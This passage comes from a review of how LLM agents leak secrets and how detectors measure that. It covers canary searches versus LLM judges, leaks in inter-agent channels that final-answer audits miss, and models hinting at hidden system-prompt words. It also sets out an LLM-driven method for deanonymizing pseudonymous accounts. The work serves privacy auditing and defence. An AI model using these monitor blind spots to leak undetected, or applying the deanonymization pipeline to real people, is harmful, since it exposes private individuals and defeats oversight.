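|---|---|---|---|
| Canary search | 0.080 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Canaries and format patterns | 0.180 | 0.989 | 0.2% |
| LLM judge | 0.926 | 0.941 | 6.2% |
| All three | 0.934 | 0.952 | 4.8% |

The canary search missed 92% of the leaks. Adding both string searches to the judge raised recall by less than one percentage point, so the searches found almost nothing the judge had missed.

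The figures imply that about half of these segments were leaks, which inflates the judge's precision. If 1% of a company's outputs leaked, only about 13% of the judge's alarms would be real. The false positive rates are also inconsistent. The table lists 4.8% for the combination and 6.2% for the judge alone, but the combination can't have fewer false positives than the judge if any tier can raise an alarm. Elsewhere in the paper, the judge's own rate on the same test set is 4.8%.

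The team chose the judge's threshold on a separate set of 100 leaks and 100 harmless segments, aiming for a false positive rate below 5%.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.972 | 0.883 | 12.4% |
| 0.65 | 0.960 | 0.917 | 8.9% |
| 0.70 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 5.6% |
| 0.72 (chosen) | 0.926 | 0.952 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.902 | 0.965 | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.854 | 0.979 | 2.1% |
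| 0.85 | 0.787 | 0.988 | 1.2% |

The judge found 79% of the leaks even at the strictest setting, so its lead over the canary search doesn't depend on the threshold. The decimals in the false positive rates are less reliable, because with 100 segments of each kind, every rate should be a whole percentage unless the team averaged several runs.

A domain expert also reviewed 100 leaks that the detector had flagged, half of them from internal channels such as messages between agents, and confirmed 94. The other six involved ambiguous medical paraphrases. This supports the detector's precision but doesn't measure its recall, because the expert saw only flagged passages.

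### Verbatim copies among the "semantic" leaks

El Yagoubi and colleagues also report that 82% of detected leaks were semantic. The percentage comes from 226 leaks, of which the canary search found 18, the format patterns 24 and the judge 184. (More than 3,400 traces contained a leak, so the breakdown covers only a small part of them.)

The 82% is the share of leaks that only the judge detected, and the share that models paraphrased may well be lower. The team credits each leak to the first tier that detects it, so leaks with neither a canary nor a standard format go to the judge. Suppose an agent copied "Reduced hours since March because of kidney failure" word for word from Joan Petrie's record but left out the reference. The first two tiers would find nothing, and the leak would count as semantic. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 184 leaks as rephrasings, and their examples fit that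 description, such as "Account balance exceeds $50,000" in place of the precise figure. But none of the tiers checks whether a fact in ordinary language was copied.

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) later reran 485 of the same scenarios on the model Qwen3-32B, with two to ten agents. They tracked one protected value per scenario and widened the first tier to search for that value as well as for canaries. They ran 122,220 checks, covering seven channels separately: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files.

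| How the check ended | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| String or format search found the value | 70,280 | 57.5% |
| Left for the LLM judge | 36,568 | 29.9% |
| No protected value had entered the channel | 15,372 | 12.6% |

The 29.9% can include cases in which the judge finds no leak, so it is not a share of leaks. Two annotators labeled 300 cases of this type and ended up with 32 leaks, 267 non-leaks and one unresolved case. If the same proportion held for all 36,568 cases, they would contain about 3,900 leaks. String and format searches would then account for about 95% of all disclosures, compared with 18% in AgentLeak.

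That extrapolation is rough because the labeled cases came from separate runs with only two agents and no attacker. The test software itself also wrote many protected values into tool and memory channels, giving models no chance to paraphrase them, so 95% probably overstates how often models copy. Even so, the reversal on the same scenarios is a good reason not to treat 82% as a measure of paraphrasing.

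Ogundoyin and Ikram separately tested a detector that doesn't know the secrets and looks for patterns and entities such as names. Before tuning, it found 62.9% of 3,262 disclosures. Recall was 85.0% for values such as names, addresses and amounts, 65.1% for identifiers and dates of birth, and 36.0% for contextual facts such as diagnoses and legal strategies. In a small follow-up test, an LLM judge found 39 of 40 disclosures and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless passages. The researchers chose a mix of disclosures the detector had caught and ones it had missed, so this result isn't an estimate of the judge's recall in ordinary use.

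### A search for the secret that found 88% of leaks

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked four agent systems that had private data in their memory, retrieved documents or tool results. In many of the prompts, they asked for "exact" or "verbatim" text. They automatically checked for the private content itself, in units such as a whole memory record or a sentence from a document.

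The researchers then labeled 200 of the outputs by hand. In 88, the model leaked a complete secret and the exact-match check found it. Another 12 contained a partial leak without an exact match, and the remaining 100 leaked nothing. The check therefore missed 12 of 100 leaks and raised no false alarms. If the 200 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 7% to 20%.

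None of the 200 outputs contained a complete secret in other words, and not all of the 12 partial leaks were paraphrases. In one, the retrieved text included the sentence "Wire transfer approval phrase: HELIOS-TRANSFER-GAMMA", and the model answered with just "HELIOS-TRANSFER-GAMMA", the part a thief would want. The check found no match because the rest of the sentence was missing. A tripwire listing the approval phrase would have caught this leak.

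### Why the estimates differ

Many of the secrets in AgentLeak had no canary, so the search could not find them. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that models have learned to suppress obvious markers, but the count may be low because few of the leaked fields were canaries. If canaries made up a third of the leaked fields, for example, 8% recall would mean the search found about a quarter of the leaks it could have found.

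Whether a study searches for a marker or for the secret itself probably explains most of the gap. Huang and colleagues searched for the secret, so every copied unit could produce a match. When Ogundoyin and Ikram added the secret to the search on AgentLeak's scenarios, string and format matching went from finding a small minority of leaks to finding most of them. They also changed the model and the channels, so the added search term can't account for the whole increase.

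Requests for verbatim text favor exact matching too, because a model that obeys them outputs the exact string the search detects. In one test, Huang and colleagues removed such wording from their prompts but kept the task. With the wording removed, the share of GPT-4o's tool calls that leaked something fell from 99% to zero, and no model leaked in more than 7% of trials in either version of the tool test. The wording therefore caused most of the leaks in that system, but too few leaks remained to tell whether those from ordinary requests are more often paraphrases.

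Partial disclosures matter less. If all 12 of Huang and colleagues' partial leaks were copied fragments, a search for each secret value would have caught them all, which would change the miss rate by only 12 points. If a stricter team also rejected half of the 184 leaks that AgentLeak's judge found as too vague, the canary search's share would rise from 8% to about 13%, so most of the difference would remain.

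Ippolito and colleagues measured a gap between the extremes. They found up to twice as much memorized text when they included near copies, so an exact search missed up to half of it.

### Leaks that never reach the final answer

A tripwire also misses leaks in any channel it doesn't scan. In AgentLeak, 27.2% of final answers leaked, compared with 68.8% of message exchanges between agents and 46.7% of shared memories. In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces (41.7%), the final answer was clean but a message or memory leaked.

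El Yagoubi and colleagues say that auditing only final answers misses 41.7% of violations, which understates their result. The 41.7% is a share of all traces, but only 68.9% of traces leaked in any of the three channels. Even with a perfect detector, the audit would therefore miss about 60% of the traces that leaked.

The gap varied by field, from 62.4% of traces in healthcare to 24.6% in corporate work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its final answers but 28.1% of its message exchanges. In a separate test without attackers, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but internal leakage remained at 31%.

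These numbers depend on a strict definition of a leak, which includes unnecessary sharing between two agents in the same company even if no outsider sees the message. A company that trusts both agents and secures its logs could reasonably consider much of this sharing less serious.

### Estimating the true leak rate from alarms

An owner who knows a detector's recall and false positive rate can estimate how many outputs really leak. The detector flags some leaks correctly and some harmless outputs wrongly, so

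flagged rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Rearranging gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an equivalent formula and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a canary search flags 20 of 1,000 outputs. If its recall is 0.08 and it raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.08 = 25%, or 250 leaks. With the 0.88 recall from Huang and colleagues, the same 20 alarms would mean about 23 leaks.

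The choice of recall figure therefore affects the result far more than the arithmetic does. Recall is also subject to sampling error. If about 500 of AgentLeak's test segments were leaks, the canary search found about 40 of them, and the 95% interval for its recall is roughly 6% to 11%. The corrected leak rate could then be from 19% to 34%, and that range doesn't account for chance variation in the number of alarms, which was 20.

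Small errors in the false positive rate also matter. If the canary search had a false positive rate of 1% instead of zero, the corrected rate in this example would fall from 25% to 14%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly assumes that recall is higher than the false positive rate. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the two are close.

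A judge with high recall avoids that instability, but its false positives make rare leaks hard to measure. AgentLeak gives two false positive rates for its judge, 6.2% and 4.8%. If the judge flagged 7% of outputs, the true leak rate would be 0.9% under the first and 2.5% under the second. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false positives dominate the error when the content being counted is rare. If the flagged rate is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative leak rate, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero.

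The formula can't correct for a detector that flags nothing. With no flags and no false positives, the estimate is zero whatever the recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a batch of agent conversations where an LLM judge reported no defects.

### Using a recall figure from another system

A published recall figure is useful in another setting only if the detector would miss about the same share of leaks there. That requires the same search list and unit of counting, and similar secrets, models and channels. Wang and colleagues, for example, consider their list of secret phrases complete for the outputs they built it from, but don't guarantee that it is complete for other kinds of task.

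An owner who counts traces needs a recall figure for traces, but AgentLeak's recall of 0.08 applies to segments. If a trace contained ten leaking segments and the search caught each independently with probability 0.08, it would flag the trace 57% of the time. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since a record without a canary won't trigger an alert in any segment. *Catching One in Five* has a similar mismatch. Its recall figure is for patterns of defects and its flagged rate is for individual turns in a conversation, so its corrected rates are only rough illustrations.

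Differences between types of secret can be just as large. Ogundoyin and Ikram's pattern detector found 85% of names, addresses and amounts but 36% of contextual facts. Its overall recall of 62.9% would overstate its performance for a law firm whose leaks mostly concern strategy. The firm could instead weight the separate recall figures by its own mix of leaks. When a secret is entirely contextual, there may be no string to search for. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives the example of "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor". A model used as a judge decided that such descriptions still identified their subject in 19 of 20 texts after simple redaction and in all 20 after rephrasing, but the model was very small and had seen the correct answers.

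Detection varies by channel even for the same type of secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector found 85.3% of identifiers and similar values in messages between agents but only 39.2% in tool inputs. How often agents reproduced values exactly also depended on the software connecting them. Among names, phone numbers and other values that the researchers could verify, agents reproduced 87% exactly under the AutoGen framework and 26% under LangChain. The 26% isn't a recall figure, because an altered account number may not be a leak, but the difference is a reason not to apply one framework's exact-match recall to another.

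Models also differ in what they leak. In a hierarchy of seven agents, Gemini 3.7 Flash forwarded identifiers such as phone numbers and account numbers in 0% to 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4% and criminal history in 63.6%. A pattern detector would probably catch a smaller share of this model's leaks than of leaks from a model that often forwards account numbers.

LLM judges also need recalibrating. AgentLeak's threshold of 0.72 found 26 of the 32 leaks in Ogundoyin and Ikram's labeled sample, while their own threshold of 0.50 found 30, with three false alarms at either setting. Their judge model differed from AgentLeak's, so the same score didn't necessarily mean the same thing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a judge's error rates across models assumes those rates stay the same.

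The safest approach is to measure recall on the system that needs monitoring. Someone has to label both flagged and unflagged outputs, which is slow when leaks are rare. At a 1% leak rate, finding 50 leaks means labeling about 5,000 outputs. Running the agents on tasks with planted secrets is faster, but the tasks and secrets must resemble the real ones.

### The studies side by side

Each miss rate in this table is measured against that study's own labels. The figure for Ogundoyin and Ikram is extrapolated from their labeled sample.

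| Study | Material checked | What the string search looked for | Type of request | Leaks missed | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | 1,000 trace segments | Canaries | Office tasks, half with attacks | 92% | Many secrets had no canary |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 outputs | Whole units of private content | Attacks, often asking for verbatim text | 12% | Some misses were copied fragments |
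| Ogundoyin and Ikram | 122,220 channel checks | Canaries, the secret value and standard formats | AgentLeak's tasks, with and without attacks | About 5% | Test software copied many values itself |

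## What can be inferred from text that never states the secret?

A reader can often work out a secret from text that neither states nor paraphrases it. For example, the company assistant's request for a hotel near a dialysis unit revealed Joan Petrie's kidney failure.

That assistant had read Petrie's personnel record, so the engineer had a place to plant a canary. A chatbot with no access to the record could reach the same conclusion from her public posts if she complained there about her low-potassium diet and asked for podcasts to fill four hours beside a machine. None of those posts states the fact, so nobody could have planted a canary next to it.

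Researchers can measure how much of a secret a system reveals in its writing or, if the system never held the secret, how much a model can infer from ordinary text.

### A secret word behind a story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story on any subject. The 15 secret words included objects such as "violin", abstractions such as "patience" and neutral words such as "invoice". A guesser, normally another copy of the same model, then saw two stories and one secret word and had to pick the story whose writer had been given that word, so random guessing would be right half the time.

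In a harder test, the guesser read a single story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word. The table gives the results of both tests and the scores under a stricter instruction to avoid every theme and image associated with the word.

| Model | Right picks, told not to reveal | Right picks, told to actively hide | Word named, told not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
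| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

No story contained its secret word, so a tripwire listing those words would have flagged none of them. Some of the stories gave obvious hints. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. When it was "cactus", Opus wrote about a woman who returns to Arizona and finds a greenhouse full of succulents. The guesser needed nine attempts to get "cactus".

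A model writing a story makes many small choices about setting, characters and events, and the secret can determine a choice when the options are otherwise about equally likely. Holtzman and West suspect that telling the model to avoid the secret word adds to this effect, because a model has to attend to a word to avoid it.

Their significance tests overstate the certainty of the results. Most of these percentages come from 420 trials, which test each of the 105 possible pairs of 15 words with each word as the target and in both orders. Those numbers fit a design with one story per word, in which each story would appear in 56 trials, but the tests treat all 420 trials as independent. A repeat with 15 randomly chosen nouns is better evidence, and the top four models still scored between 60% and 70% in it.

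Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, since a score reliably below 50% also carries information. That conclusion is weakly supported for GPT-5.4 and Gemini under the ordinary order. When other models read GPT-5.4's stories, Opus picked correctly 43% of the time and DeepSeek 50%.

### Why an order to hide the word backfires

With the stricter instruction, six of the seven models scored far below 50%. For the word "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at the kitchen wall and then drives off at over ninety. The guesser sees this story next to one that hides another word, say "copper", and must pick the one that hides "patience". The angry story looks like the worse match, so the guesser wrongly picks the other one.

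A guesser with no information would be wrong half the time, but GPT-5.4 was wrong in 91.2% of trials. A person who knew about the order in advance could therefore reverse every pick and be right in 91.2% of trials, which is better than any model managed under the milder order. Reversing the picks only after seeing the results would prove nothing. Telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences helped less than reversal would have. It raised Opus to only 59.5% and left most of the other models below 50%.

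Sonnet's stories show that avoiding a word can reveal it. Under the stricter order, it wrote about a lighthouse for 10 or 11 of the 15 words, including "violin" and "copper". When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Anyone who had read several of its stories could have noticed that the usual lighthouse was missing.

The stricter order did make the word harder to name. Across all seven models, the guesser named it in 45 of 210 trials under the milder order and in 2 of 210 under the stricter one. Naming a word with no candidates to choose from is much harder than choosing between two, so such an order could help a company whose readers have no idea what the secret is. It would help much less against a rival that already suspects an acquisition and only wants to know which of two firms is the target.

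### Short jokes, small models and decoys

Short jokes leaked nothing measurable, with scores between 46% and 55%. Nobody can learn a secret from output that would be the same whatever the secret was, and Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four, it told the library joke that it also told when it had no secret.

Jokes averaged about 12 words and stories about 450, but length is only part of the explanation. Long jokes of about 450 words leaked for several models, with Sonnet at 72% and DeepSeek at 70%. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, and only Llama's clearly leaked. An essay's fixed structure leaves the writer fewer free choices, so assistants that mostly fill in forms may also leak less.

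Leakage rose with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while the 70-billion version scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 went from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. But if each model read its own stories, the study's default, a small model may have written revealing stories that it couldn't interpret. Reading ability does affect the score, since Opus picked correctly among DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, while DeepSeek did so 78% of the time.

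Holtzman and West also tried telling the model to focus on a decoy word. This worked almost perfectly for Llama. Picks for the real secret fell to 51%, and picks for the decoy reached 71%. Opus and DeepSeek improved by 16 to 19 points, and Sonnet hardly improved at all.

The effect would probably be weaker in an office than it was in the experiment. The experiment's prompt contained little except the secret and the task, so not much else could influence the story. A personnel assistant works from long documents and usually writes about a set subject. Nobody has yet shown how much of the effect remains under those conditions.

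### A theorem about Hangman

Holtzman and West describe a mathematical result as the theoretical foundation for their findings, but it concerns a different problem. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that hosts the word-guessing game and must choose a word, keep it private and answer the player's guesses. Standard chat systems discard a model's private reasoning after each turn, so by the next turn the model has only the visible conversation and no record of the word it chose.

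According to the theorem, such a chatbot cannot guarantee both that every answer fits the word chosen at the start and that the conversation leaves at least two words possible until the game settles which one it is. Suppose "cat" and "cot" both fit so far, and the player guesses the letter A. The right answer is yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "cot". The visible conversation is identical in both cases, so the chatbot gives the same answer, or the same random mix of answers, and cannot always be right. It could write its word into the conversation, but then the player would see it.

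The proof assumes that the chatbot chooses a new word each time and has nowhere to store it. A program that always plays "cat" would formally meet both conditions, because its word is built in. Baldelli and colleagues also found that giving the model a private memory made its answers consistent again.

A system prompt is this kind of private memory, since the model can consult it at every turn and the user can't see it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model must leak its system prompt. The only evidence for that kind of leakage comes from the stories. Baldelli and colleagues' experiments don't add to it, because they used a string search to detect leaks of the hidden word, which would miss a chatbot that only hinted at the word.

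### Working out a city and an age

A system that never held the secret has to combine clues to infer it. Suppose a forum has 100,000 Australian members, 20,000 of them in Melbourne. One member, who never names a city, complains that she always gets stuck at an intersection waiting to make a hook turn. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, and drivers use it mainly in Melbourne.

Suppose one in 100 Melbourne members has written about a hook turn on the way to work, compared with one in 10,000 members elsewhere in the country. The comment could then have come from any of 200 people in Melbourne or 8 elsewhere. The probability that a guess of "Melbourne" is right is 200/208, or about 96%.

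The same member mentions that she was in her last year of school during the Sydney Olympics. Those were in 2000, when most final-year pupils were 17 or 18, so she is about 44 in late 2026. If members' ages are spread evenly over 50 years, about four of the 200 Melbourne candidates remain. A remark about playing the cello may leave one. A search of her posts for "Melbourne" or "44" finds nothing.

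*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) established that language models can infer personal details from text that never states them. In one example, GPT-4 read a comment that mentioned a hook turn and inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, because the city is known for that traffic manoeuvre. The team then tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The best result was 85% accuracy with one guess and 95% with three. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models did this at 1/100 of the cost of human readers and in 1/240 of the time.

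These percentages measure how often a model agreed with the researchers, who had read the profiles and labeled what they could work out. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true. The researchers labeled only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes, so the 85% applies only to the minority for which people had found enough clues.

The team also ran the posts through tools that remove personal information. The models could still infer many attributes, including location and age, partly from regional slang that the tools had left in.

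### From attributes to names

AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues, used four cooperating AI agents to extract personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts, with a reported accuracy of 85% to 92%. Du and colleagues still searched LinkedIn by hand to put names to the accounts, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process of deanonymization, or linking a pseudonymous account to a real person.

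Researchers started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, handles and web addresses. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the summary. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 87. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

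The team also tried transcripts that people had already redacted, from interviews Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and it named 11. The researchers judged nine of these identifications correct but could not confirm them.

To see what the language model contributed, Lermen and colleagues ran a larger test that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. Their system first extracts identifying details from each account's posts. It converts these into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and finds the 100 accounts closest to each profile. One model picks the best candidate, and a stronger model checks the match and scores its confidence. The system reports a match only when that score is high enough.

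With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the full system found 45.1% of the accounts. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, and an older method that compares fixed lists of attributes, such as cities and employers, found 0.1%.

More text made people easier to find. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the team split each user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the system correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. A monitor that judges each post separately would miss how clues add up across posts, as they also do when someone combines several numerical answers.

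The Hacker News figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links to their own LinkedIn page isn't trying to stay hidden, and may mention their employer or city more freely than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a study of anonymized court decisions in which even the best models struggled to identify people. Still, an attempt costs a few dollars per target, so an attacker doesn't need a high success rate.

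### Records with the names removed

Companies and hospitals often delete names, dates and addresses from records before sharing them. *A False Sense of Privacy*, by Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), measures how much an outsider can still learn from what remains.

The outsider in their test already knows three facts about a person, such as a medical complaint the person mentioned to a friend. The team paraphrased these facts so that their wording would not match the record. A search program finds the sanitized record closest in meaning to the paraphrased facts. A language model then breaks the person's original record into single facts and scores how well the retrieved record supports each one.

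The table shows results for patient descriptions from US medical licensing questions. The first two numerical columns give the share of information that remained, judged by meaning and by shared wording, respectively. The last gives a small language model's accuracy on the exam questions using each version.

| Version of the record | Remaining, by meaning | Remaining, by wording | Exam accuracy |
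|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 29% | 69% |
| After Microsoft's Azure removal tool | 74% | 27% | 67% |
| After a model removed details and paraphrased the rest | 67% | 17% | 67% |
| After three rounds of guessing and removing attributes | 47% | 19% | 62% |
| Synthetic records | 48% | 24% | 61% |
| Synthetic records with strict differential privacy | 8% | 15% | 41% |
| No record | – | – | 44% |

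The widely quoted figure is that 74% of the information survives Azure's commercial tool. That figure is better compared with the 85% for untouched records, which score below 100% partly because the search sometimes finds the wrong person. The tool therefore reduced the score by 11 points. An auditor who measured only shared wording would have estimated that 27% of the information remained, and would have seen hardly any difference between the original and cleaned records.

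The tool removed identifiers, as designed, but left the medical history, social habits and test results. These details help an outsider find the record and also make it worth finding. When the outsider knew the last three facts in a record, often laboratory results, the search found the right Azure-treated record 82% of the time. With the first three, typically age, sex and main complaint, it succeeded 62% of the time.

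Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change a system's output, protected the records far better. But the resulting text was so poor that the small model did slightly better with no record.

These patients came from exam questions, and real attackers may not know three facts from the record. The tool also scored 74% on a second set of records, real conversations with ChatGPT, so the result doesn't depend on the exam format. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) had already explained that whether a phrase is private depends on its context, so no general rule can tell a program which words to delete. For example, "Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings" reveals private information in Petrie's calendar, though it wouldn't in most others.

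### Facts that no training document states

A model can also infer a fact from clues scattered across its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of short exchanges about "City 50337". Each exchange gave only the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. When the researchers then asked what City 50337 was, the model answered Paris, even though it could not see any of the exchanges or write out its reasoning.

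A person could find the city using a globe. One distance places the city on a circle, a second narrows the possibilities to two points, and a third usually shows which one is correct. The model had to do something equivalent during training because it was given no distances at test time.

The researchers repeated this with five cities and ten trained copies of the model, which named the correct city 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned only which five cities were involved would score about 20%. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers compared such scores with how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name.

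The statement that City 50337 was Paris appeared nowhere in the training data, so a developer who searched for it would have found nothing to remove. A canary in every exchange could help show that the model had trained on those exchanges, but the answer "Paris" would not contain the canary.

The effect was unreliable even in these purpose-built tests. The same model learned simple arithmetic functions from examples but struggled with more complicated ones. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time probably couldn't make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

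Later work has reproduced the city result only partly. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Gemma 3 12B by adding small adjustable components and leaving the original weights unchanged. The model almost completely failed the city and function tests with components in every layer, but often succeeded with a component in one well-chosen layer. That component had mostly learned to add nearly the same list of numbers to the model's internal signals each time, which pushed the model toward a concept it already had. On this account, training leads the model to treat the code name as "Tokyo" because that makes all the distances easier to predict, and the model never reasons from the distances to a city.

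Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether GPT-4o could infer a chatbot's name from its behavior. They trained the model on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. They then showed the model a conversation in which it appeared to have answered in German and asked it for its name. Seeing the conversation made it more likely to say Pangolin. The model failed for the other two chatbots, and for one of them the evidence made it less likely to give the correct name.

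Models can struggle to combine even two learned facts without written reasoning. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models that could say who someone's closest friend was and when that friend was born. The models were 97% accurate on the separate facts but still failed when asked directly for the birth date of the person's closest friend. Training on combined questions helped only for people who had appeared in such combinations. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the ability to combine facts this way barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, and it mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

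Larger commercial models do better. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) lists recent results by Ryan Greenblatt in which models combine two or three facts without writing anything down, and calls them a notable update on earlier work. The difficulty of combining facts internally also matters less in practice than these experiments suggest, because most assistants can write out intermediate steps. A monitor can read those steps, whereas a model that combines the facts internally outputs only the conclusion.

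### Is an inference from available facts a leak?

If Petrie has described her diet publicly, a chatbot that infers from it that she has kidney failure has taken nothing from her employer. A chatbot may also guess from general knowledge. If asked what a payroll officer in Leeds earns, it can give a typical salary and happen to be right without having learned anything about Petrie. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, cites a 2022 paper by B. Jayaraman and D. Evans whose title raises this objection: *Are attribute inference attacks just imputation?* In statistics, imputation means filling in a missing value with a likely one.

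The reply is to measure what the output adds. An auditor gives a guesser some background facts, counts how often it gets the secret right, and then repeats the test with the system's output included:

gain = accuracy with the output − accuracy without it.

Suppose 100 employees have each reduced their hours because of one of five illnesses. A guesser that sees only their ages and job titles names the right illness for 30 of them. If it also sees the assistant's travel bookings, it gets 75 right, so the bookings raise its accuracy by 45 percentage points.

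The auditor can then find out how much of that gain came from the personnel records by having the assistant make the same bookings without access to the health entries and testing the guesser again. If the guesser now gets 33 right, 42 of the 45 points depended on the records. The other three came from elsewhere, perhaps from requests the employees had made themselves.

The chatbot that read only Petrie's public posts never had access to her record, so removing access would change nothing. The objection is therefore right that her employer leaked nothing. But someone who reads the chatbot's answer may still learn something new about her health, and the gain measures that.

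How much a model's output reveals about a secret depends on who is guessing. If a model computes its output O from public text T alone, a guesser with unlimited ability who has read T learns nothing more about the secret S from O, written I(S; O | T) = 0. Real readers do learn from O, because they haven't read ten years of someone's posts and may not know what a hook turn is. A sensible baseline is a person with the time, money and knowledge of a realistic snooper.

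Several of these experiments include a comparison without the secret or the source text. Guessers named Opus's secret word in 14 of 30 trials and never named it from stories written without a secret. With only 30 trials, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 64%. In the medical test, the small model answered 44% of questions correctly with no patient description, 69% with the original description and 67% after Azure's tool had processed it. The original description therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and the processed version raised it by 23. That is good for a hospital that wants useful data, but it also means that most of the clinical detail survived.

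The 85% that Staab and colleagues report is an accuracy, so the gain over guessing without the text must be smaller. About a quarter of their labels were for sex, and for those labels, always guessing the more common sex would be right at least half the time.

An average gain can also hide large differences between secrets. GPT-5.4's overall score of 42% looks close to guessing, but the guesser picked the right story every time for "entropy" and only 4% of the time for "copper". An auditor should therefore report the gain for each kind of secret. The auditor should also use the strongest guesser available. If Holtzman and West had relied on DeepSeek to read Opus's stories, they would have measured 67% instead of 78%.

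## How do totals, averages and combined answers expose individuals?

A report gives the average salary of a department's twelve employees as £61,000. One of them leaves, and the next report gives an average of £60,000 for the remaining eleven. The total was 12 × £61,000 = £732,000 before the departure and 11 × £60,000 = £660,000 after it. If nobody else's pay has changed, the person who left earned £72,000. Neither report contained that figure, so an exact-match tripwire for it would not have triggered.

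Privacy researchers call this differencing. A colleague needed the other three salaries to work out Joan Petrie's from her team's average, but here a stranger can do the subtraction from two published averages. A rule against publishing averages for fewer than ten people wouldn't help, because both groups are large enough. Rounding helps somewhat. If the company rounds both averages to the nearest £1,000, the leaver's salary could be anything from £60,500 to £83,500. Rounding to the nearest £100 leaves a range of only £2,300.

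### Reconstructing a database from approximate answers

More answers make more elaborate calculations possible. Suppose researchers know which of four people, A, B, C and D, have an illness, and answer only questions about groups of three. They report two cases among A, B and C, two among A, B and D, one among A, C and D, and one among B, C and D. No single answer shows whether a particular person is ill. But the answers add up to six, and each person is in three of the groups, so there are two cases in all. Both are in the first group, so D is healthy. Both are also in the second group, so C is healthy, and A and B are ill.

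In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that adding small errors to the answers does not prevent this. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. The attacker knows who is in the database and wants to learn one yes-or-no secret about each person. For every possible subset of people, the attacker asks how many have "yes" as their secret. The attacker then checks every possible list of secrets and keeps any that fits all the answers.

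Every list that survives is mostly right. Suppose there are 100 people and each answer is off by at most 5. If a list marks 11 people who have the secret as not having it, the attacker has already discarded that list. One of the questions was about exactly those 11, and the answer must have been at least 6, while the count based on the list is 0. The difference is more than the 5 allowed. The same argument rules out a list that marks 11 people as having the secret when they don't. A surviving list can therefore be wrong about at most 10 people in each direction, or 20 of the 100 in total.

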